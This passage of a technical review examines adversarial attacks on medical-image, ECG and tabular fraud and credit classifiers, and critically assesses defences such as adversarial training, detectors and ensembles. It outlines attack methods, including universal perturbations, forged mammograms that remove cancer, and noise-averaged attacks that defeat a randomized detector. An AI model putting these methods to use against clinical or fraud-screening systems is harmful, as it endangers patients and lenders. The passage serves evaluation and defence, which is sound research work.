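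Image acquisition also varies between scanners and protocols, even when it is called standard. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol scored 0.05 lower on average on scans from others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A rule fitted to one hospital's scanners would probably reject some real scans from another.

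Review by a clinician may be the strongest check, but it only helps in hospitals where someone looks at the image as well as the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses faint noise, because the model's wrong answer doesn't match what the image plainly shows.

### Tiny changes to cancer scans

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to tell cancerous lesions from harmless ones. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs. They rescaled all the pixel values to have a standard deviation of 1 and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD:

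| Largest change per pixel (ε) | CT | Mammogram | MRI | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 81.9% |
| 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 60.0% |

Ranking the MRI network worst on these figures would be misleading. With two classes, an attack that reverses every answer also corrects the network's mistakes, so the remaining accuracy equals the original error rate. The original error rates were 6.36% for MRI and 23.57% for mammograms, exactly the accuracies at ε = 0.006, and for CT the two figures are within about one point of each other. The attack therefore seems to have reversed nearly every answer on all three kinds of scan. An attacker who left the existing mistakes alone could have brought the accuracy close to zero.

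The MRI network was the hardest of the three to attack. At ε = 0.001, the CT network's accuracy fell by 66% of the amount it would fall if every answer were reversed, compared with 59% for the mammogram network and 37% for the MRI network.

A change of 0.004 standard deviations may be too small for some files to store. If an image has 256 grey levels and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 levels, the change is 0.2 of a level, and saving the image would erase it. Medical files often have more levels. The original mammograms in the study by Zhou and colleagues have 16 bits per pixel, or 65,536 levels, and on that scale the same change is about 51 levels and would survive saving. A tester should therefore save the altered image in the hospital's own format and reload it before counting the attack as a success.

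### Are medical images unusually fragile?

Joel and colleagues conclude that medical images are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than other images. Changes below 0.004 were enough to make their networks misclassify most of the medical images, while the photographs required changes above 0.01 and the handwritten digits above 0.07. The researchers suggest two causes. Medical images are so alike that a small change may move one far outside the range the network has learned. The networks may also be larger than the task requires, which can make the loss rise steeply around each image.

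The second idea comes from Ma, Niu and colleagues (2021), who also found that medical images can be attacked with smaller changes than ordinary photographs, but that the altered images are easy to detect. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) write in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* that the signals a network computes from altered medical images are almost completely separate from those it computes from clean ones, whereas for photographs the two overlap. A simple classifier can therefore use those signals to pick out most of the altered scans.

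In the comparison with photographs, the medical networks learned from a few thousand images at most and the photograph network from tens of thousands, so the fragility could come from a shortage of training data. But more data doesn't remove it. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 191,027 chest X-rays. Noise of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half of one grey level in an ordinary image file, still misled it easily.

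Undefended networks for medical images are clearly very fragile. There is weaker evidence that the images themselves cause this fragility. A fair test would compare medical images with other images, matching the number of training images, the resolution and the number of classes.

### One change for every image

PGD computes a new change for each image, which an attacker may not have time to do inside a working clinic. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a single change that works on most images. Their program starts with no change and picks a training image at random. It computes a small gradient step that would help fool the network on that image, adds the step to the change while keeping the total within a size limit, and then moves on to the next image.

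Unlike the fields of a loan record, the pixels of a scan have no equations linking them, so an attacker can add the same pattern to every scan. These are the results for Inception V3, a widely used network, with the size of the change given as a share of the average image's L2 length:

| Images | Classes | Size of change | Answers changed | Changed by random noise of that size | Answers changed after retraining |
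|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 4% | 92.2% | 14.1% | 82.1% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 6% | 70.2% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4% | 81.7% | 2.4% | 46.7% |

Hirano and colleagues describe the changes as almost imperceptible. In a version that limits the change to each pixel separately, 4% is about 10 of 256 grey levels, many times the half a grey level that misled the X-ray network.

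An attacker can also choose which class the network assigns. An attack that changed the images by only 2% made the network classify 94.4% of the skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under random noise, and 96.1% of the chest X-rays as normal, compared with 52.8%.

The last column of the table shows the results after the group retrained each network on images altered in this way, in five rounds with new patterns each time. Retraining worked fairly well for retinal scans and hardly at all for skin lesions. The apparent improvement on X-rays is misleading because the retrained network called most of the attacked X-rays normal. Half the test images were normal, so a network that calls every attacked image normal changes its answer on about half of them. Retraining worked better against attacks that aim for a chosen class. It cut their success rate to that of random noise on retinal scans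 and X-rays, and from about 95% to about 30% on skin lesions.

The attacker needs to know which network the clinic uses. Patterns made for Inception V3 changed about 45% of answers on skin lesions in networks of other designs, but only about 10% on X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Patterns aimed at a chosen class didn't transfer at all. All seven networks had started from training on the same ordinary photographs, but this wasn't enough to make these fixed patterns, at least, transfer reliably. Finlayson and colleagues had expected the shared training to make substitutes easy to build.

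### Altered mammograms and the people who read them

Zhou and colleagues forged mammograms and found that removing cancer misled a diagnostic model more easily than adding it. The model missed 42 of the 44 cancers it had originally detected once the researchers removed the cancerous tissue. When they added cancer to 319 images that the model had correctly classified as healthy, it changed its classification of 209.

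Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, about half of them fake, and said whether each was real. They next studied 100 pairs of real and fake images side by side, and took the test again with new images:

| Reader's experience | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | Fakes caught after training | Real images accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
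| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The share of fakes a reader catches means little without the share of real images they accept. The least experienced reader caught 44% of the fakes but also did not accept 39% of the real images, which is barely better than guessing. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly gained from the training. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more fakes afterwards, mainly because they doubted more images of every kind.

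Removing cancer from an image is the more dangerous change for a patient, and before the training the readers caught between 24% and 68% of the images altered this way. Radiologists in a clinic might catch fewer because they aren't looking for fakes. But they have the patient's earlier scans and notes, which could help them, as could seeing the images at full resolution instead of shrunk as they were in the study.

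### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin. The smoothness of these signals is the constraint on medical data that researchers have most clearly built into an attack. Xintian Han and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Nature Medicine* that ordinary PGD leaves small square waves in the trace that no heart could produce. They therefore designed an attack that smooths its changes during the search, using a bell-shaped curve to average each point with its neighbours. Wiedeman and Wang (2024) report in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* that the smooth attack fooled a single network 74% of the time.

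In Wiedeman and Wang's tests, limiting attackers to smooth changes gave little protection. They used a public set of single-channel traces that a model sorts into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Their undefended model, an ensemble that averages the outputs of several networks, was 83.8% accurate before the attack. With a small budget, PGD cut accuracy to 66.8% and the smooth attack cut it to 68.9%. With a budget five times as large, the figures were 2.8% and 3.3%. As with loan records, the constraint mostly stops attacks that aren't designed to satisfy it.

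A change that fools one network in an ensemble often fools the others, so Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways of making the networks differ. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training if the internal signals of one network can predict those of another. Partitioning splits the trace by frequency and gives each network a different part.

They also measured how much the ensemble's networks disagree, as a sign that its answer may be wrong. The measure is the uncertainty (entropy) of the average answer minus the average uncertainty of the individual answers. Suppose one network gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 0.693. Each network alone has an uncertainty of 0.325, so the result is 0.368. The result is zero whenever the networks agree, whether both give 0.9 or both give 0.5. A hospital could send traces with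 high values to a clinician.

These are the results for the smooth attack with the larger budget. A good outcome means that the ensemble was right and confident, or wrong and uncertain:

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Good outcomes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 12.1% | 46.9% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 3.9% | 66.4% |
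| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 59.2% | 61.0% |

(The last column is an average over all possible thresholds for calling an answer uncertain.)

The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble misclassifies almost every attacked trace, but it flags most of its errors. This is useful if attacks are rare and a clinician has time to read the flagged traces. Adversarial training classifies far more attacked traces correctly. However, on a second, harder dataset with 12 channels and nine classes, it lowered accuracy on clean traces from 80.3% to 58.4%, while the ensemble left it unchanged. Training each network takes nearly six hours, and decorrelation adds only about ten minutes.

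The attacks in these tests are designed only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knew about the flag would also try to make the networks agree on that answer, which is harder. A hospital would need to see results from tests of this stronger attack before relying on the flag.

### Training on attacked scans

Adversarial training also helps classifiers of medical scans resist attacks, but mostly when the changes to the image are small. In 2021, Joel and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Accuracy on images attacked at ε = 0.002 rose from 26.9% to 67.7% for CT, from 27.7% to 63.4% for mammograms and from 24.3% to 87.2% for MRI, but the gains were smaller at larger ε.

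The usual cost is lower accuracy on clean images. Han and colleagues traced part of this cost to batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network according to their average and spread across a batch of images. Attacked images have a different average and spread, so a single set of rescaling parameters has to serve two different populations. Their method keeps two sets:

1. Take a batch of scans and run ten steps of PGD on each, with ε = 0.005.
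2. Pass the clean scans through the network with the first set of rescaling parameters and compute the loss.
3. Pass the attacked scans through with the second set and compute the loss again.
4. Add the two losses and adjust all the parameters. Everything except the rescaling is common to both.

Adversarial training with one set clearly hurt performance on two small datasets, of knee MRI and lung CT, but with two sets the group found no significant difference from ordinary training on those datasets or on the chest X-rays. The X-ray network also did about as well as an ordinary one on 22,433 images from another institution, though it did slightly worse on a few conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Six radiologists looked at maps of the pixels that most influenced each network and rated from 0 to 5 how well each map pointed to the disease. For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 with ordinary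 training and 2.69 with the new method.

The software has to choose one of the two sets of parameters for each new scan without knowing whether the scan has been attacked. The equal performance on clean images comes from the first set, while the training against attacks uses the second. The main results don't show how well the first set classifies attacked scans, even though a hospital that wanted full accuracy would use that set. To get both benefits, the hospital would need a detector to direct each scan to the right set.

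Later work has looked for training methods that avoid this choice. Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, added a term that steers the network away from spurious patterns, and report better results than several earlier methods on 9,548 mammograms. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined attacked images with augmented ones, meaning copies with random alterations such as a change of contrast. Their loss is

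L(attacked image) + λ × disagreement(clean, augmented, attacked)

The first term trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly. The second, with weight λ, penalises it for giving different answers to the three versions of the image. An earlier method used the clean image in the first term, which kept clean accuracy high but reduced robustness somewhat. On X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report better robustness than six other training methods, along with high clean accuracy and better results when the contrast changed. The contrast test matters to hospitals even without attacks, because an ultrasound image loses contrast when the operator presses too hard.

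Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that it did not significantly change how well a network found and located targets in CT images, a task used to compare scanner settings. This task is narrower than diagnosis.

### Detectors

A detector is meant to recognise altered scans so that the hospital can set them aside before the diagnostic model processes them. Joel and colleagues (2023) trained five detectors on clean and attacked images. The best, a ResNet network, correctly classified 100% of CT scans and mammograms and 90% of MRI scans as clean or attacked when the perturbation size was ε = 0.004. A random forest classified only 67.1% of the mammograms correctly. All the detectors did worse on smaller changes, although such changes also fool the diagnostic model less often.

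The group then compared defences on a test set of half clean and half attacked images:

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the detector's accuracy excludes the attacked images it caught, while the adversarially trained model has to classify every image. Patients whose images are caught get no reading from the model.

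These detectors were trained on one kind of attack and tested on similar ones. An attacker could instead avoid the changes that make altered scans easy to detect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, note that Ma and colleagues attributed this ease of detection to changes spread widely outside the diseased area. *LatAtk* first outlines the lesion with one network and then changes only the pixels inside it, using an extra loss term to preserve the texture. A detector that relies on background noise would have little to detect.

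### A noise test for radiology

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector that needs no training. It works in four steps:

1. Run the diagnostic model on the scan and note its score.
2. Add faint random noise to the scan and run the model again.
3. Repeat the second step eight times and take the median.
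4. Raise an alarm if the score has moved by more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean scans.

The detector is based on the idea that noise barely affects the score of a clean scan but disrupts the carefully computed change in an attacked one, moving its score back towards the right answer. It caught 94.8% of attacked scans on average and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones, in tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs with three networks and four attacks. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for a single-step attack on retinal photographs.

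These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer, which is reasonable because a failed attack does no harm. On one X-ray model, including those failures and the scans that the model had misread even before the attack lowered the detection rate to 86.1%.

A more serious problem is that the attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This left each altered scan just over the boundary between the two answers, where a little noise can easily push it back. Suppose a model calls any scan scoring below 0.5 healthy, and a detector flags any scan whose score moves by more than 0.10 under noise. If an attack lowers a diseased scan's score from 0.95 to 0.45 and stops, noise might raise it to 0.85, and the detector would flag the scan. If the attack continued to 0.02, noise might raise the score only to 0.06, and the detector would miss it.

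A simple calculation suggests that much stronger attacks are possible. Suppose a model adds up 50,000 pixels, each with a weight of the same size w. An attack that moves every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 0.01 × 50,000 × w = 500w. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by 0.03 × √50,000 × w, or about 6.7w. The noise is three times as large at each pixel but has about a seventy-fifth of the effect. Real networks aren't simple sums, and the detector presumably works because the score curves sharply near a barely successful attack. But there's no obvious reason for the score to curve sharply near a stronger one.

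Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method because noise destroys the attacker's changes to the scan, but they report no attempt to build such an attack. A technique for attacking defences that use randomness has been public since *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). At each step, the attacker adds many samples of noise to the scan, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. The resulting change fools the classifier with or without noise, so this detector would miss it.

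Similar detectors have also fared poorly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including one that also added noise to an image and checked how the scores changed. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska dismiss a rival detector, which measures how far an image's internal signals lie from normal ones, because it does well against typical attacks but is vulnerable to adaptive ones. So far, they have reported results for their own detector only against typical attacks.

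Even at the published rates, most alarms would be false. If 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans had been altered, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 300 clean scans. A radiologist could review all of the flagged scans, but if the alterations were only faint noise, the altered scans would look the same as the clean ones.

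## Does adversarial training work on financial and medical records?

Adversarial training has produced some large gains on loan and patient records, but also some useless networks, which can have higher published accuracy than good ones. It made scan classifiers harder to fool, mostly when the changes to the scans were small.

### The training loop for records

Adversarial training on financial and medical records follows the loop that Mądry and colleagues described, except that the attack on each batch has to keep the altered records within the domain constraints as well as the budget. The network then trains on both altered and unaltered records, each labelled with its correct outcome.

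In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues attacked a randomly chosen half of the records. These include records of good borrowers, which are altered to look like those of defaulters. No borrower would make that change, so part of the training protects the lender against an unrealistic attack.

The training budget doesn't have to match the one used in testing. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses an L2 budget of 0.3 in training and 0.5 in testing, so the test attacks could be larger than any used in training. For *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues used the same budget for both.

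Adversarial training has to generate new adversarial examples in every pass through the data because the network changes as it learns. According to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, this usually takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Thorough attacks take much longer. Simonetto and colleagues report that the gradient attack CAPGD runs 75 times faster than the genetic search MOEVA. If CAPGD adds ten minutes to each pass, MOEVA would add about twelve and a half hours.

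Attacks on real objects can be even slower. AIMED alters Windows malware and runs each altered program in an isolated machine to check that it still works, which takes about 45 seconds per example. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore trained on only 1,500 original programs, which required about 19 hours of attack time.

Two versions of adversarial training take less computation. In adversarial retraining, the program generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. This also works for random forests, which don't learn in passes. In adversarial fine-tuning, the program trains the network normally for most passes and uses adversarial examples only in the last few.

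### The 2024 results on loans and patients

Simonetto and colleagues adversarially trained all five *TabularBench* networks and attacked them with CAA, which combines CAPGD and MOEVA. Each cell gives the accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training:

| Network | LCLD, no attack | LCLD, attacked | WiDS, no attack | WiDS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 75.5% → 77.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
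| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 77.5% → 78.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 72.3% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 77.6% → 62.6% | 63.8% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 79.7% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

Adversarial training makes TabTransformer and RLN much more robust on loans. If every bad borrower ran the attack, the adversarially trained TabTransformer would flag about 141 of the 201 bad loans in every 1,000 loans, compared with about 16 for the ordinary one. Adversarial training also causes more false alarms. With no attack, the number of good loans TabTransformer flags rises from about 307 to about 358 per 1,000 loans. For RLN, the increase is only about 16.

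The gains on patient records are smaller, partly because the undefended networks had lost less accuracy under attack. VIME hardly improved on either dataset, and STG, the most robust network before adversarial training, got worse on both. These results are repeatable. In 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reported 69.9% for TabTransformer, 63.0% for RLN, 10.2% for VIME and 13.4% for STG on loan records under attack.

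### When a network gives everyone the same answer

These accuracies cover only bad loans and deaths, so a network that flags every case scores 100% and one that flags none scores 0%, with or without an attack.

On LCLD, the adversarially trained TabNet flagged no loans. Its accuracy over both classes was 79.9% only because borrowers repay that share of loans. On WiDS, it predicted death for about 98% of patients, and its accuracy over both classes was 10.4%. The rise from 5.3% to 58.4% under attack is no improvement, because a hospital couldn't use this network even if nobody attacked it.

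The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) exposes such failures because it accounts for true and false positives and negatives. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On LCLD, adversarial training lowered TabTransformer's MCC only from 0.254 to 0.233 and RLN's from 0.255 to 0.245, so their gains under attack are real. TabNet's MCC fell from 0.262 to 0.

A collapsed network may still rank loans better than chance. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a network gives a random bad loan a higher risk score than a random good one, and random guessing gives 0.5. TabNet's AUC on LCLD was 0.656 after adversarial training, down from 0.722. A lower threshold would make it flag some loans again, but how well it would then resist an attack is unknown.

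Simonetto and colleagues tuned their models to maximise AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This is a sensible choice for unbalanced data, but a network could collapse without any sign of it during tuning. They also checked whether the synthetic data used to train some of the collapsed networks was the cause, and found no difference between it and synthetic data that worked. TabNet collapsed on LCLD without any synthetic data, so synthetic data can't be the only cause.

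Ranking models by robust accuracy favors those that fail in this way. In one view of the *TabularBench* leaderboard, the top STG model for botnet traffic has 98.3% accuracy under attack, but only 1.3% of the traffic it flags is botnet traffic.

### Adding synthetic records

Simonetto and colleagues also trained the networks on synthetic records created by six methods. Five are neural networks that learn to imitate the real data, including CTGAN and TVAE. The sixth, Cutmix, takes two real records of the same class and replaces a random half of one's fields with the other's. Done naively, this can give a loan the amount of one borrower and the instalment of another. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and the program attacked half of each kind.

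The table gives accuracy on attacked LCLD loans for three of the six methods. In brackets is the share of all applicants, good and bad, that the network flags when nobody attacks, calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Network | Adversarial training alone | With CTGAN | With TVAE | With Cutmix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.3% (51%) | 78.5% (60%) | 66.5% (46%) | 71.0% (49%) |
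| RLN | 63.0% (45%) | 54.3% (52%) | 64.3% (44%) | 47.0% (35%) |
| VIME | 10.4% (41%) | 76.8% (59%) | 66.1% (45%) | 52.9% (35%) |
| STG | 12.1% (8%) | 81.2% (63%) | 67.8% (45%) | 36.2% (19%) |
| TabNet | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) |

The bracketed figure, the share of applicants flagged, is a useful baseline because flagging that share at random would catch the same share of bad loans, and no attack could change that. STG with CTGAN has the highest accuracy in the table, 81.2%, but it reaches this by flagging 63% of applicants. STG with TVAE catches 67.8% of attacked bad loans while flagging only 45% of applicants, about as many as an ordinary network. Most lenders would probably prefer the TVAE version.

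Synthetic data can make adversarial training more effective, as it did for VIME. After adversarial training alone, VIME did far worse under attack than random flagging. Adding any of the six kinds of synthetic data raised its accuracy under attack above 52%. The same data without adversarial training left it at 2% or less. Nobody has explained why VIME needed both.

On WiDS, TVAE raised VIME from 52.1% to 61.8% and RLN from 66.6% to 71.1%. With CTGAN, both networks scored 100%, but they predicted death for every patient. Their AUCs were 0.482 and 0.425, so unlike TabNet on LCLD, they had no useful ranking to recover.

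Simonetto and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and their results support this. They also write that Cutmix was often the best, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, but their detailed results don't seem to support that. Among the adversarially trained networks, Cutmix doesn't have the highest robust accuracy in any of the 15 combinations for loans, patients and phishing addresses. They may have ranked the methods by some other measure or left out more of the collapsed networks, but leaving those out would not put Cutmix first on loans.

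They also report that, after adversarial training, networks with higher ordinary accuracy had higher accuracy under attack. On LCLD, the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.15 after standard training. Both accuracies rise when a network flags more people, so the correlation may mostly reflect how many people each network flags. It is weak evidence that accurate models are also robust.

### Two figures for the same network

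STG's results on LCLD also appear to conflict between papers. The introduction of *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gives 81.5% as the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained STG, whereas *TabularBench* gives 12.1%. However, the results table in the former paper gives 13.4% for this network, down from 16.7% before the attack. *TabularBench* reports 81.2% for an STG trained both adversarially and with CTGAN data, so the 81.5% probably refers to that model.

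Two versions of one network differ by almost 70 points in accuracy under attack, but the attack accounts for little of that gap. It lowered accuracy from 15.6% to 12.1% in one version and from 82.0% to 81.2% in the other. The first version flags 8% of applicants and the second flags 63%. Their AUCs are 0.679 and 0.700, so they rank loans about equally well. If a bank set both to flag the same share of applicants, they might perform much more alike, though the bank would have to rerun the attack to be sure.

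### Changing the examples instead of the model

Tabular foundation models offer a different place to put the adversarial examples. A defender can alter the past loans in the model's context and leave its parameters alone. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* calls this adversarial in-context learning:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Set one part aside, give the model the other four as its context, and attack the records in the part set aside.
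3. Put the altered records back into the context with their correct outcomes.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then divide the context differently and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the original version of a record, so the changes don't build up from round to round. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models' parameters on adversarial examples. These are the accuracies under CAA:

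| Model and data | No defence | Parameters fine-tuned | Context attacked with CAPGD | Context attacked with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 9.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| TabICL, LCLD | 10.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| TabPFNv2, WiDS | 30.8% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, WiDS | 30.5% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

(The fine-tuning also used CAA.)

The gain doesn't come from flagging more people. With no attack, TabPFNv2 caught 60.1% of bad loans on LCLD before the change and 60.8% after it. Its MCC fell only from 25.4 to 25.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The largest drop in MCC was TabICL's on WiDS, from 42.0 to 39.4.

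This makes the defence attractive for a bank that already uses such a model, but the best ordinary networks still do much better on loans, at 69.9% for TabTransformer and 63.0% for RLN. Neither foundation model collapsed on any dataset, whereas STG and TabNet did badly on LCLD. Fine-tuning may also work better than the table suggests, because the researchers changed the parameters in very small steps, with a learning rate of one millionth.

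The strength of the defence depends heavily on which attack is used to build the context. With a context built by CAPGD, TabPFNv2 kept 42.0% accuracy on loans attacked by CAPGD but only 14.7% under CAA. On phishing addresses the figures were 94.7% and 25.9%, so testing with CAPGD alone would have made the phishing model look almost immune. Building the context with CAA defends better but is slow, because one complete CAA attack on a foundation model takes about an hour on a graphics processor. The genetic search accounts for more than 90% of the computation.

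### Fraud and credit models in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues compared several defences in August 2026, using PR-AUC instead of accuracy on one class. PR-AUC covers all thresholds, so a network can't improve its score just by flagging more people. The attack was CAPGD with the rules enforced and the immutable fields frozen, except on CCFD, whose anonymised fields have no rules:

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Clipping, attacked | Ensemble, attacked |
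|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

On LCLD, adversarial training removed the whole effect of the attack. It raised the score from 0.105 to 0.316, and chance can't explain the rise because the score varied by only about 0.004 between training runs. The gains on the two payment datasets are less certain, because there were only three runs and the scores varied by 0.02 to 0.05. On IEEE-CIS there was also little to gain, since freezing the fields had already stopped most of the attack.

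The CCFD results provide very little evidence about whether adversarial training works. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which left about ten fraudulent CCFD payments in each test. The undefended network's score varied by 0.262 between runs.

Clipping limits every numeric value to within three standard deviations of the average. It had little chance of working against this attack, which moves each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, the attack can move a payment from one standard deviation above the average to at most 1.1, which is still well within the limit. On Sparkov, clipping made results much worse, perhaps because unusually large amounts are a sign of fraud and clipping hides how large they are.

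The ensemble averages the scores of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. Zeng and colleagues include it to compare models, not to protect the network. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030 under attack, slightly below the 0.035 that random scores would get.

The main doubt about the LCLD result is that CAPGD generated both the training examples and the attacks. After the same kind of training, TabPFNv2 seemed far more robust to CAPGD than it really was, and Zeng and colleagues leave broader tests with CAA and MOEVA to future work. The *TabularBench* results are somewhat reassuring, since TabTransformer and RLN kept most of their accuracy on LCLD under CAA. But the *FraudBench* network has a different design, and VIME's 10.4% shows that one network's success doesn't carry over to another. *FraudBench* gives no score for the adversarially trained networks without an attack, so a bank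 can't tell from it how much the defence lowers the score on ordinary data.

### Can cheap, invalid examples do the job?

Plain PGD is fast and comes in standard software, and it needs nobody to write down any rules. If training on its invalid examples also protected a model against valid ones, a bank could skip the hardest part of the work. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on botnet traffic, text and Windows malware. In each case they trained one model on cheap examples and one on valid examples, then attacked both with a realistic attack. These are some of the accuracies under attack:

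| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the low-compute attack was plain PGD, and none of its examples met the constraints of real network traffic. Training on them still gave complete protection against FENCE, a gradient attack that does meet those constraints, and reduced ordinary performance less than training on FENCE's own examples. For text, the low-compute attack misspelled words ("pKorly executed comedy") and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms ("faintly executed comedy"). Training on the misspellings helped a little against the synonym attack.

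For malware, adversarial training with PGD or MOEVA examples did not help against AIMED. All of MOEVA's examples satisfied the constraints that Dyrmishi and colleagues had listed for malware, but that was not enough to make them resemble what a real attacker could produce.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by the direction and size of the changes that attacks make to a record. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks change a record in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles. For the loan whose amount falls from 10,000 to 8,000 dollars, a valid attack lowers the rescaled amount by 0.05 and the rescaled instalment by 0.044. An invalid attack that lowers only the amount has a similarity of 0.75 to the valid one. An invalid attack that lowers the amount by 0.05 but raises the instalment by 0.044 has a similarity of only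 0.13. A network trained on such examples would learn about a combination of changes that will never occur.

The average similarity between unrealistic and realistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. An attack's size is the distance it moves a record, divided by the distance from the original record to the nearest real one that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. In the malware test, the average size was about 42 for the realistic attack and about 0.02 for the unrealistic ones. The low similarity and small size show that the unrealistic malware examples were in the wrong places and far too close to the originals.

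This explains the failure on malware well, but not the difference between text and botnets. The directions of the changes were about equally similar in both. Their sizes matched better for text (0.90 and 0.84 on film reviews) than for Neris, where FENCE's changes were four times as large as PGD's, yet the examples that took less computation worked much better on Neris. Dyrmishi and colleagues add two further reasons: synonyms produced more varied examples than misspellings did, and both botnet attacks relied mainly on the same field, the number of bytes sent from one port.

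The models trained with PGD had a perfect score on botnets against FENCE, which follows gradients, but they may still be vulnerable to a longer search. In the 2024 tests on the same collection of traffic data, gradient attacks failed completely against networks that a genetic search later broke.

Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test financial or medical records, but *FraudBench* may contain an indirect test. Zeng and colleagues write that they generated their training examples with CAPGD, but do not say which version. In *FraudBench*, the unmodified version ignores the rules. If they used that version, then training on almost entirely invalid examples protected the LCLD network against valid ones.

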